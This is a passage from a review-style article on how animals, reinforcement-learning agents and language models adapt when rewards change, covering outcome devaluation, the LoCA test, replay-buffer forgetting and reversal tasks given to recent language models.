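An agent can also detect the change by comparing recent rewards with earlier ones, then discard its old estimates if the difference is larger than chance would explain. But a detector can only monitor options that the agent is still trying. It would detect that a favourite lever had stopped giving rewards, but it would have missed the restored Forgotten Ritual because the agent had stopped taking the card. Detection algorithms therefore often also include some forced exploration.

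An agent choosing between two levers can retest either one in a single trial. *Slay the Spire 2* has hundreds of cards, and some are useful only in combination, so trying one of them alone may not reveal its value. Wang and colleagues addressed this by requiring an agent, in half of its training games, to take every card it was offered from one related group. In its other games, the agent began to choose these cards itself, starting with the one that was useful alone and then adding those that depended on it.

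## Does an agent apply a changed reward to situations it has not revisited?

A two-lever reversal can't show whether an agent uses what it learns in one situation to change its behaviour in another. The agent chooses between the same levers whose rewards have changed, so it can relearn their values directly by pressing them again. Many decisions, unlike these lever presses, come several steps before the reward.

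Suppose a rat has learned to turn left at a junction because the left corridor ends in food. An experimenter then carries the rat to the end of that corridor, where it finds no food. If the rat has only stored a value for turning left, that value is still high, because it has not turned left since the food disappeared. It can adapt only by resampling, which means making the choice again and experiencing the new result. If the rat instead knows that turning left leads to the place it just found empty, it can turn right on its next run. This is adaptation by propagation, in which the rat applies new reward information to an earlier choice. Researchers call an agent model-free if it learns only from the results of its own choices, and model-based if it also learns where its choices lead and uses that knowledge to plan.

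SpireZero, the card-playing agent, seems to have had trouble with a single step of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that it recognised when the weakened Forgotten Ritual would give energy but did not first remove another card to make that happen. A second agent, AlphaDefect, behaved the same way.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

To test whether animals apply a changed reward to situations they have not revisited, psychologists make a reward less attractive, a procedure called outcome devaluation. In an influential 1981 study by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another for free. The researchers then paired one of the foods with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, while the rats were away from the lever. Rats that had learned to dislike the lever's food later pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free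 food. The lever gave no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned from new presses that pressing now led to food they disliked.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* shows why the test has to be unrewarded. Rats that had received amphetamine before training kept pressing the lever after lithium chloride had made them averse to the food. They visited the food tray less often, so they had learned that the food was bad, but they did not apply this to the lever. When the lever began to deliver the food again, the rats in the saline group pressed less. They could adapt by resampling but not by propagation, and a rewarded test alone would not have revealed the difference.

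Many laboratories now devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, rats learned that one lever gave pellets and another gave sugar water. They then had an hour of free access to one of these in a separate cage, followed by ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. The researchers repeated the test with the other food and calculated

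devaluation index = (valued presses − devalued presses) / (valued presses + devalued presses)

A rat that presses 60 times for the food it still wants and 20 times for the other food scores 0.5 on the index. Using two levers matters because a full rat may press less for any food, which would lower both counts without necessarily changing the index.

Rats often apply a changed reward to a lever they have not pressed since the change. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, all three groups pressed less for the devalued food before either lever had delivered anything in the test. When devaluation does not reduce pressing, psychologists call the pressing a habit and often attribute it to long practice. But *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports rats that were insensitive to devaluation at the start of training. A single test therefore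 describes an animal at only one stage of learning, and a rat that does not adjust to devaluation in one test may do so later.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar test for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The agent moves through a space with two goals, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. It is rewarded only for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. A small area with a one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that enters or starts there can't leave until the episode ends.

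| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the area around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In phase 1, the agent learns the whole space. In phase 2, it sees that T1 has become worse but cannot visit anywhere else. It receives no signal marking the change.

Only one reward has changed, but the best route is now different from almost every square. In the first experiments, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 3%. At that rate, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps further away. The grid was only 25 squares long and 4 wide, so T1 was the better goal from nearly every square. Once the reward at T1 drops to 1, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps further away. To head for T2 from the middle of the grid, the agent must combine the new reward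 at T1 with what it remembers from phase 1 about everything else.

The original version scored the agent in phase 3. The researchers paused learning at regular intervals, started the agent about halfway between the goals, and recorded the fraction of runs, f, that reached T2 within a time limit. They then added up the shortfalls:

LoCA regret = sum of (1 − f) × training steps between tests

For example, if tests come every 1,000 steps and f is 0 at the first test, 0.5 at the second and 1 at every later test, the regret is 1,500. This regret is measured in training steps, unlike the regret used in reversal tests, which is measured in lost reward. An agent that has already worked out the new routes in phase 2 scores 0.

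On the grid, an agent that learned a model and replanned every route after each step had a LoCA regret of 0. Its regret was still 0 when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth, which made it slower than Q-learning at learning the task from scratch. The model-free methods Q-learning and Sarsa had regrets of 39,520 and 14,920.

However, having a model was not enough for an agent to adapt. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead. Predicting further ahead helped when the agent learned from scratch, but LoCA regret rose from 1,680 with one step to 24,870 with two and 34,770 with five. With the five-step model, the first two phases did not help at all. Its predictions depended on the agent continuing to behave as it had in phase 1, when it was heading for T1.

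The researchers also tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method (lower is better). MuZero still needed to resample situations after the reward changed.

### Why the test became simpler

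Two years later, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the regret score with a yes-or-no judgment of whether an agent adapts, because the score depended heavily on the time limit and on where the test runs started. Also, if moves sometimes went in a random direction, even a perfect agent could end up at the wrong goal and have a regret above 0.

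They also objected to measuring retraining in phase 3. By then the agent can go anywhere, so it adapts by resampling, which most reinforcement-learning methods can do. How long this takes depends on things like exploration and how well the agent represents what it sees. A regret of 0 shows that the agent propagated the change, but the difference between regrets of 2,000 and 20,000 may have little to do with the model.

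In the revised test, researchers start the agent from positions throughout the space in every phase and compare its average reward with the best possible. An agent that gets close to the best in phases 1 and 2 counts as adaptive, and one that does so only in phase 1 counts as non-adaptive. The test does not classify an agent that never masters phase 1. Phase 3 becomes an optional check on whether a failing agent could learn the new task at all.

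### What passed and what failed in 2022

Wan and colleagues tested simple agents on the grid, then two deep-learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Both use camera-like images to learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Their task was to move a jointed arm to one of two targets. The researchers also tested versions of Dyna, an older method that updates its values using experience simulated by its model.

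| Agent | Verdict | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, planning from random positions | Adaptive | |
| One-step model, planning only from the current position | Non-adaptive | Values change only near T1 |
| Two-step model | Non-adaptive | Predictions assume the old behaviour |
| Sarsa | Non-adaptive | No model |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, full replay buffer | Non-adaptive | Old rewards distort the model |
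| PlaNet and DreamerV2, buffer cleared at the change | Non-adaptive | The model forgets the rest of the space |
| Modified Dyna with a linear model | Adaptive | |
| Dyna with neural networks | Non-adaptive | Old rewards or forgetting |

The three model-based agents on the grid had learned phase 1 about equally well, so their performance there did not predict which would adapt. Reward in phase 2 was also a misleading measure of adaptation. Sarsa earned more than the two model-based agents that failed, because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. The other two no longer favored T1 but had not learned to reach T2, so they mostly moved back and forth without earning anything.

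The failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 point to a dilemma about whether to keep old data in the replay buffer. If the old data stays and the model predicts the average stored reward for T1, it will rate T1 above T2 until two-thirds of the stored visits to T1 come from after the change. If the old data drops out, the stored visits to T2 are lost as well. The agent can't replace them while it is confined to the area around T1, so catastrophic forgetting sets in. The replay buffer can also distort comparisons in ordinary reversals.

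The linear version of Dyna avoided this because each update affected the predictions for only a few similar situations. It also needed to plan from situations it had visited. The original version planned from artificial inputs that matched no real situation, and it failed.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A year later, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a way to make the deep-learning agents pass. Their buffer deletes the oldest experience from the same neighbourhood as the new one, whereas an ordinary buffer deletes its oldest experience overall when it is full. New visits to T1 replace old visits to T1, so the memories of T2 stay.

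To learn which situations are neighbours, the agent first explores at random, and a network learns to give similar codes to situations one action apart. With a buffer that uses these codes, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2 still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2, which is what it would predict if half its stored visits were out of date. This prediction was higher than the reward of 2 available at T2, so the agent had no reason to switch to T2.

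This is good evidence that stale and missing memories had caused the earlier failures, since the researchers changed little else. But the solution depends on random exploration reaching most of the space. It also assumes that neighbourhoods stay the same, which would not hold if, say, a new wall separated two places. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, so the result may not extend to tasks that require longer plans.

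Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran two harder versions of the test. One added random noise to every reward. The other also made the area around T1 slippery in phase 2, so that moves there sometimes failed. Ordinary agents failed both versions. Agents with local forgetting passed both, as did agents with the researchers' own design, which learns rewards separately for different regions and retrains only the part for the region that has changed.

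The noise was fairly mild. The drop from 4 to 1 was at least four times its standard deviation, so a single visit to T1 would usually have revealed the change. An 80/20 reversal is much more ambiguous. The test also suits the new design unusually well, because the design divides the space by reward and the test has exactly three reward levels. The agents consistently divided the space into three regions: T1, T2 and everywhere else.

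### A verdict that ignores speed

Alver and colleagues' agents adapted much faster than those with local forgetting, but both count as adaptive under LoCA because the classification depends on final performance after long training. In one of their grid tasks, agents had 300,000 steps to learn the original rewards and then 1.5 million steps in the four squares around T1. An agent could take most of those 1.5 million steps to learn one changed reward and still count as adaptive, so LoCA can't replace a transition curve.

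The test result can also depend on when training stops. On a similar grid, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible reward in phase 2 and then got worse. For a while, the buffers held enough new visits to T1 to correct its value and enough old experience for the agents to remember T2, but then the old experience ran out.

LoCA is also designed not to test exploration. SpireZero ignored the restored Forgotten Ritual because it never tried the card, whereas a LoCA agent starts phase 2 right next to the changed reward. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as a tool for analyzing one ability, not a benchmark of general skill.

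They also write that adapting is "impossible to achieve without an internal world model". That is true only if very simple models count as world models. An agent could store one set of moves for reaching T1, another for reaching T2, and a value for each goal. When T1 gave less reward than expected, the agent could switch to the other set, much as a win-stay/lose-shift agent switches levers. It would need to know which moves lead to which goal, but would not need to predict anything along the way. Adding a third goal would not rule out this strategy, though changing the route to a goal might.

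### Newer world-model agents

PlaNet and DreamerV2 are now old systems, but they still shape the discussion. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, an October review by Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), relies on the 2022 results in its account of LoCA. It also notes that the test is narrow and that the agent restarts after every episode, unlike an agent whose actions have lasting consequences for it.

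Recent experiments with DreamerV3, the next version, have mostly changed how the agent's body responds rather than where the rewards are. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) trained it to control a simulated walker, then halved the strength of the walker's motors, either permanently or in alternating periods. The table shows average scores after the change, over five runs.

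| Change | Full replay buffer | Newest 10,000 experiences | Varied sample of old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors weakened permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors weakened and restored in turn | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Old experience still hinders DreamerV3 after a lasting change. In the alternating condition, which resembles a serial reversal, old experience was worth keeping because it kept becoming relevant again. The size of the change also matters. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) found that discarding old experience helped when gravity doubled but hurt when it rose by only half.

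None of this shows whether DreamerV3 would pass LoCA. The walker experienced its weakened motors at every step, so it could adapt by resampling. An agent that kept only its newest experiences in LoCA would forget T2, as DreamerV2 did. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that robots adapted to altered dynamics within 10,000 to 40,000 steps, and leaves reward changes to future work.

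An agent with an accurate world model might still fail to adapt. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), agents learned several tasks in turn. Their world models retained the earlier tasks, but the actor, the separate network that chooses actions, forgot them. The researchers fixed this by having the actor practise old tasks inside the world model and copy its own best simulated attempts. In LoCA, an agent with the same weakness could correctly predict the new reward at T1 and still go there because its actor followed the old policy.

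*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) gives a theoretical treatment of the idea behind local forgetting. Its algorithm decides separately, for each action in each situation, how much past data to use. It starts with the newest data and adds older data for as long as a single average reward is consistent with all of it. In LoCA, this rule would discard the old reward of 4 at T1 once enough new visits contradicted it, but keep the old reward of 2 at T2, where there was no new data. Full replanning would then give the right route from everywhere. However, the paper's guarantees assume that the agent knows when changes may occur and always has some chance of sampling every situation, which phase 2 of LoCA rules out.

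## Can recurrent networks and language models reverse without changing their weights?

An agent can adapt to a reversal with its weights frozen if something else carries information from one trial to the next. In a recurrent network, the activity of the units carries this information and changes with every outcome. In a language model, the information is in the context, the text the model reads before it answers, to which the experimenter adds each choice and its result. Training ends before the test begins, but it sets the weights that determine how the agent responds to a missed reward.

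### Learning carried by activity

One unit is enough to show how this works. Suppose its activity, x, is positive when the network prefers the right lever and negative when it prefers the left. After each trial,

new x = 0.67·x + 0.33·e

where e is 1 if the outcome favours the right lever (a reward there or a loss on the left) and −1 if it favours the left. The weights, 0.67 and 0.33, never change. If x starts at −1, one loss on the left lever raises it to −0.34 and a second raises it to 0.10, so the network switches. These are the same numbers as for the value learner that had a learning rate of 0.33 and updated both levers. Its learning rate has become a fixed connection in the network, and the choices are identical.

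In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed that reinforcement learning can produce such a network without anyone designing the update. They trained a recurrent network on a long series of problems with different rewards, with its previous choice and reward as inputs. No fixed preference suited every problem, so the network could do well only by using its activity to track which option was currently good. It still adapted after they froze its weights. They proposed that the prefrontal cortex works similarly, with dopamine slowly training its connections while its activity does the fast learning. Harlow's monkeys, which learned to solve new problems after a single choice, may have improved in this way.

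Kim and colleagues trained their networks more directly, to compare them with the monkeys whose brain activity they had reanalysed. Each network chose between options rewarded 70% and 30% of the time, and the reward probabilities swapped once near the middle of the block. A Bayesian model estimated when the swap had happened from the network's choices and rewards. The researchers then trained the network to keep choosing the original option until a few trials after the estimated swap, then switch abruptly.

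The 40 networks that learned the task kept choosing an option through occasional losses and dropped it after several losses in a row. After a swap, they took about as long to switch as the monkeys did. Each unit's activity would fade within about 20 milliseconds on its own, but a trial lasted 500 milliseconds, so the networks must have learned connections that preserved information between trials. When the researchers disturbed the activity that tracked the probability of a reversal, the networks' choices shifted, which suggests that the networks used that activity.

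The researchers trained the networks to switch abruptly, so the result does not show that a network trained on reward alone would do the same. The editors of *eLife*, which published the work, called the evidence incomplete, partly because of how the networks were trained. However, Kim and colleagues note that activity in a reward-trained network from the 2018 work shifted across trials in a similar way.

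### Old outcomes in the context

A language model can reread every earlier trial, so old outcomes keep affecting its choices unless it gives them less weight. Suppose an option paid off on 40 of its first 50 trials and then dropped to a 20% chance of reward. A model that weighted every outcome equally would have to try the option about 50 more times before the option's average reward rate fell to 50%. Outdated rewards in a replay buffer cause the same problem.

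*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, sets three requirements for claiming that a language model adapts to change. Researchers should show that the model's behaviour changes after the shift without weight updates, compare different ways of handling its memory, and look for failures caused by outdated context. Most reversal tests of language models meet only the first requirement.

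Models can also stick to one option when another is equally good. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose between X and Y, which were each rewarded 25% of the time. DeepSeek chose each option half the time on average, as people did. But the share of X choices had a standard deviation of 0.45 across runs, compared with 0.18 across people. With a mean of one half, a standard deviation that large means most runs settled almost entirely on one option. This didn't reduce the expected reward, since the options were equally good, but models also rarely rechecked the worse option when one was clearly better.

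### Three language models on a changing task

The same research group then tested reversals in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 repeatedly chose between two planets, E and V, and each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. The researchers told the models that the better planet might change several times, and allowed only a one-letter answer. Before each choice, they gave the model the full list of its earlier choices and outcomes.

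The task had three states. In the first, planet E won 80% of the time and planet V 20%. In the second, both won 50% of the time, and in the third, E won 20% and V 80%. The state changed once the model had made at least 7 of its last 10 choices correctly, or after 16 trials if it had not. The states always came in the same order under the fixed schedule. Under the random schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model completed 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule.

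| Agent | Schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration (trials) | Regret after a change (coins) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
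| Humans | Reference data | 0.50 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, people switched about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 less than a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek hardly ever.

A lose-shift rate of 0.21 to 0.24 isn't necessarily a sign of rigidity. An agent that switches after two losses in a row has a similar rate, and that rule works well on an 80/20 task. But such an agent leaves the worse option after about 2.8 trials on average, close to the human figure here, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 took at least seven. DeepSeek took much longer than either.

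The totals look worse against simple baselines. The two planets' chances of winning add up to 1 in every state, so random choices would win 125 times on average. An agent that always knew the better planet would win roughly 160 to 175 times. No model came near that, partly because the task changed state as soon as a model was doing well. DeepSeek won 84 times on the fixed schedule, fewer than the 100 to 115 wins it would have got by choosing the same planet every time. It must have switched at bad moments, perhaps often moving to a planet just as that planet became the worse one.

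Wang and colleagues also plotted how often each agent chose the better planet around a change. The curves for people, Gemini and GPT-5.2 fell sharply at the change, which the researchers took as consistent with abrupt updating. But the curve would fall for any agent that had formed a preference, however slowly it then adapted, because a different planet is now the better one. Over the next ten trials, the two models' average accuracy rose gradually. As with animals, a gradual rise in the average could come from slow relearning or from abrupt switches that happened on different trials.

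### Do random changes make the models more rigid?

All three models had longer perseveration under the random schedule, but lower regret and more wins. Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictability made the models more persistent, and that this rigidity can coexist with a better total score. However, if their published definitions are read literally, at least part of this pattern comes from the scoring.

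They scored perseveration in every block where one planet was better, by counting how many trials in a row, from the start of the block, the model chose the planet that had been better in the last such block. That planet is always the wrong choice under the fixed schedule, but it can still be right under the random schedule. After a block in which E is better, there is a one-half chance that the tied state comes next, and then a one-half chance that E becomes better again. About a quarter of the scored blocks therefore have the same better planet as the previous scored block, and in those blocks the formula counts correct choices as perseveration.

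The same quarter of blocks would lower regret, because a model that keeps its old preference there incurs no regret. If regret in the other blocks stayed the same, the average would fall by 25%, from 403 to about 303 for Gemini and from 459 to about 344 for GPT-5.2. The reported values are 317 and 369. The change in scoring could therefore account for the whole improvement in these two models, without any change in their behavior. DeepSeek's regret fell by 43%, which needs further explanation.

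For perseveration, the correct runs could explain the whole increase only if they averaged about 18 trials for Gemini and 22 for GPT-5.2, but a block lasts at most 16 trials. However, DeepSeek's averages of 20 and 27 also exceed that limit, so the count apparently continued into later blocks. This fits the published formula, which stops counting only when the model chooses the other planet. This is another reason some of the counted choices may have been correct.

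The schedules also differ in how often a real reversal follows a tied block, in which the model may already have started to drift away from its old choice. Half of real reversals do under the fixed schedule but only a third do under the random one, which could lengthen perseveration under the random schedule without making the model more rigid. The random schedule also has about 25% fewer real reversals per block, so it is not more volatile in that sense. Scoring only the real reversals, and stopping each count at the end of the block, would show how much of the effect remains.

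### What the fitted parameters add

Wang and colleagues fitted two value-updating models with separate learning rates for wins and losses. The second model also moved the unchosen planet's value in the opposite direction to the chosen planet's, at a fraction of the same rate. The table gives the second model's estimates for the random schedule, with wins counted as 1 and losses as −1. The last column, calculated from these estimates, gives the number of consecutive losses that would remove a preference if the two planets started with values of 0.8 and −0.8.

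| Agent | Win rate | Loss rate | β | Fraction for unchosen planet | Losses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.40 | about 45 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.15 | 5.6 | 0.71 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 3.8 | 0.82 | 8 |
| Humans | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 2 |

DeepSeek seems to have learned almost nothing from losses, since its learning rate for losses was close to zero in both fitted models and on both schedules. The evidence that Gemini neglected losses is less certain because it depends on which model the researchers fit. In the simpler model, Gemini's learning rates for wins and losses were about equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

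Neither model includes a tendency to repeat choices regardless of value, and Wang and colleagues note that this omission could make β look too high. They also suggest that language models misjudge whether a loss is noise or a sign of change, but they did not fit a hidden-state model, which would have been the natural test.

### Inferring the swap or relearning each answer

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task that better separates the two explanations. Each session had four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", and the correct answer to each was left or right. Every 15 to 32 trials, all four answers reversed without warning. An agent that relearns each word separately will get all four wrong once, while one that infers the reversal from its first error can get the other three right, like the monkeys that saw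 eight pictures.

The researchers labelled a session "inference present" if the agent did significantly better than chance on the second word it met after each reversal. In those sessions, accuracy was near zero on the first word and rose on the second to over 90% in people and about 80% in the models. But this rise follows from how the sessions were labelled, because with 10 to 16 blocks in a session, an agent had to get roughly 75% to 90% of the second words right to pass the test.

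The share of sessions passed is more informative. Openly available Llama and Qwen models passed 16% of sessions, compared with at most 5% expected from guessing. Their average accuracy on the second word was 45%, slightly below chance, so they mostly did not carry the reversal over from one word to the next. Larger models passed more often. Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also passed more often, but they were tested in only 27 sessions in total.

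People passed more often than the models, but the comparison favours people. The researchers excluded 17 of the 58 participants because their overall accuracy was below 80%. Someone who relearned all four words perfectly, with one error on each, would make four errors in an average block of about 23 trials and score about 83%. A few more mistakes would have excluded that person, while someone who inferred the reversal could make more mistakes and still be included. The models only had to perform above chance just before the reversals.

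The open models also had a different task from people. After each answer, the researchers added the correct answer and its reward to the transcript, whatever the model had chosen, so the models never saw their own mistakes. This tests whether they can infer a change from seeing a correct answer, but not whether they can learn it from a missed reward.

Zeng and Wang trained the open models on other sequences from the same task, with different words and orders, and then froze the weights again. The share of sessions that passed rose from 16% to 76%. In a second experiment, they trained the models only to represent the two sets of answers more consistently across words, and the share rose to 43%. So these models can make the inference with frozen weights, but their usual training had mostly not prepared them to do so on this task.

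### Predicting choices and making them

Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices, had a reversal task in its training data. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, it predicted choices better than Llama 3.1-70B, the model it was built from, but reversed less well when it made the choices itself. In some of the 32 simulated sessions, it kept choosing the first option after the rewards switched. In others, it chose each option about half the time. Llama's choices looked more like a normal reversal.

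Centaur may predict well by following the switches in someone else's record, as a model that only repeats the last choice would, even if it cannot start a switch itself. When it plays alone, the transcript contains only its own choices, and a long run of the same answer may make it more likely to repeat that answer.

This result is limited because the choices Centaur predicted in this task came from a value-updating model with a learning rate of 0.5, not from people. The researchers used human data for their other two tasks, including a card-sorting test on which Centaur made many more perseverative errors than people did.

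Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Bench*, also found no advantage for Centaur over Llama across seven psychological tests. One was an 80/20 reversal halfway through 40 trials, which they gave to 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The five models that scored below 50 points kept their old preference after the swap. Most of the others adapted, often with a strategy like win-stay/lose-shift.

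The scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues compared a moving average of each model's last five choices with the true reward probability. Between reversals, an agent that always chose the better option would be off by 0.2, since its average is 1 and the true probability is 0.8. An agent that chose the better option on a random 80% of trials would earn less reward but get a higher score, because it would be off by only about 0.13 on average.

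In another of their tests, rewards were certain and swapped every two trials. Win-stay/lose-shift is correct only half the time on this schedule, because it misses the first trial after every swap. A model that learned the pattern could be right every time, but none of the 16 did so over 20 blocks.

### When the prompt contains an outdated rule

Sometimes the context includes a statement as well as a list of outcomes. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play rock–paper–scissors, choosing on each trial whether to face Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, choosing the better option, say Sam, gave a 70% chance of winning. For the next 40, Alex was the better choice. Some prompts also included a description that was accurate at first, such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

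All four models responded to the change more slowly after reading such a description. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed their choices, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were more flexible. People show a similar effect, which psychologists call rule-governed insensitivity.

GPT-5.2's behaviour here contrasts with its moderate speed in the planet task, where the instructions warned that the better option might change. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the prompts may not be the only reason. But a language model's reversal score depends on what the prompt states or implies about the rewards, and a model that relies on a user's statement is making a slightly different mistake from one that does not respond to losses.

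### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested models in a more practical setting, as agents on scheduling tasks. The agents had three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then split each session into three copies with the same history. In the first copy, B kept working. In the second, A started working again, which is a reversal. In the third, group C worked for the first time. The table gives the share of turns in the phase after the split on which the agent completed its task.

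| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Gemini scored 74% after the reversal and only 80% on the control copy, where nothing changed, so most of its errors were probably not due to the reversal. All four models had more trouble with a group that had never worked than with one that had worked before.

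GPT-5.5 did well without fully switching. After the reversal, only about half of its calls to the three groups went to the one that worked, because it kept trying the others. The test didn't penalize the agent for calling several groups, so this was a sensible way to guard against failure, but it would be wasteful with slow or expensive tools.

Ye's main score is the share of calls that went to the working group, multiplied across successive phases. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14. Ye then added a win-stay/lose-shift instruction, which told the models to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. So GPT-5.5 could already switch cleanly, but it handled the task differently without the instruction. The instruction was right for this task because tools did not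 fail by chance, but it would be wrong for tools that sometimes do.

### Does it help to reason first?

Many of these tests required an immediate answer, but current models often write out their reasoning before they respond. This might help a great deal, since a model could write that an option has failed four times in a row and that the rewards have probably swapped.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps language models reverse is mixed so far. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt tested each model with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning did little to reduce the effect of an outdated description, though this varied between models. On the reversal task in *Reflection-Bench*, models performed about the same whether they answered directly or reasoned first.

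Card-sorting tests support the same conclusion, at least for small models. The player has to discover whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B sorted 31% of cards correctly with the standard instructions, while a version trained to reason sorted 14% correctly. With added advice on strategy, the two scored about the same. Qwen3-8B, which reasons, scored 47%, compared with 30% for the older Qwen2-7B. Healthy adults score about 77%. The reasoning models often wrote thousands of words without reaching an answer, or invented cards.

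Choosing one of the three rules at random would give about 33% correct, so most of these models had barely learned the first rule. They made few perseverative errors because they had no settled rule to persist with. More capable models can show the opposite pattern. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports more perseverative errors than other errors, and *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports performance on a par with people.

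In Li and colleagues' card-sorting test, average accuracy was 80% on the first rule, shape, then 44% on colour and 26% on number. When shape returned, accuracy rose to 76%. The models may have kept applying the first rule they learned, or shape may just have been easier for them. The rules always came in the same order, so the test can't distinguish these explanations.

All the models in these studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. GPT-5.5, the most capable of them, also gained the most from a single added instruction. Larger models did better in Zeng and Wang's test too, so the slow switching of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 may be weak evidence of how current models that reason before each choice behave.

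*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) suggests where reasoning should help. Models and people sampled four buttons, one of which was biased towards red, and then had to name the biased one. Extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions models drew from their evidence, and the best models matched or exceeded people at this. It only modestly improved their choice of which buttons to sample. In a two-option reversal with mirrored rewards, both choices are equally informative, so the agent mostly needs to draw the right conclusion. When a neglected option improves and the current one stays the same, as with SpireZero's restored card, the agent first has to try the neglected option again, so reasoning may help much less.

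## Does a reversal score measure a general ability?

GPT-5.2 adapted moderately slowly in the planet task and hardly at all when its prompt contained an outdated description of an opponent. A researcher could use either result to measure the model's flexibility, but the two would give different impressions of it. Psychologists face the same problem with animals, because they often treat a reversal score as a measure of behavioural flexibility, a general ability to adapt when circumstances change. Whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure is a question of construct validity.

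Some behavioural ecologists would rather drop the term "behavioural flexibility". Researchers have applied it to reversal learning, opening puzzle boxes, reaching around a transparent barrier for food, and even how far foraging snails retract their soft tissue. These critics argue that the term covers several abilities, because results on one test rarely match results on another. Birds that reverse quickly are often no better than others at opening puzzle boxes, and sometimes worse. Among the great apes, orangutans are the best at reaching around barriers but the worst at a puzzle that requires one new solution after another. In song sparrows, males with more songs did better on the barrier test and worse on reversal.

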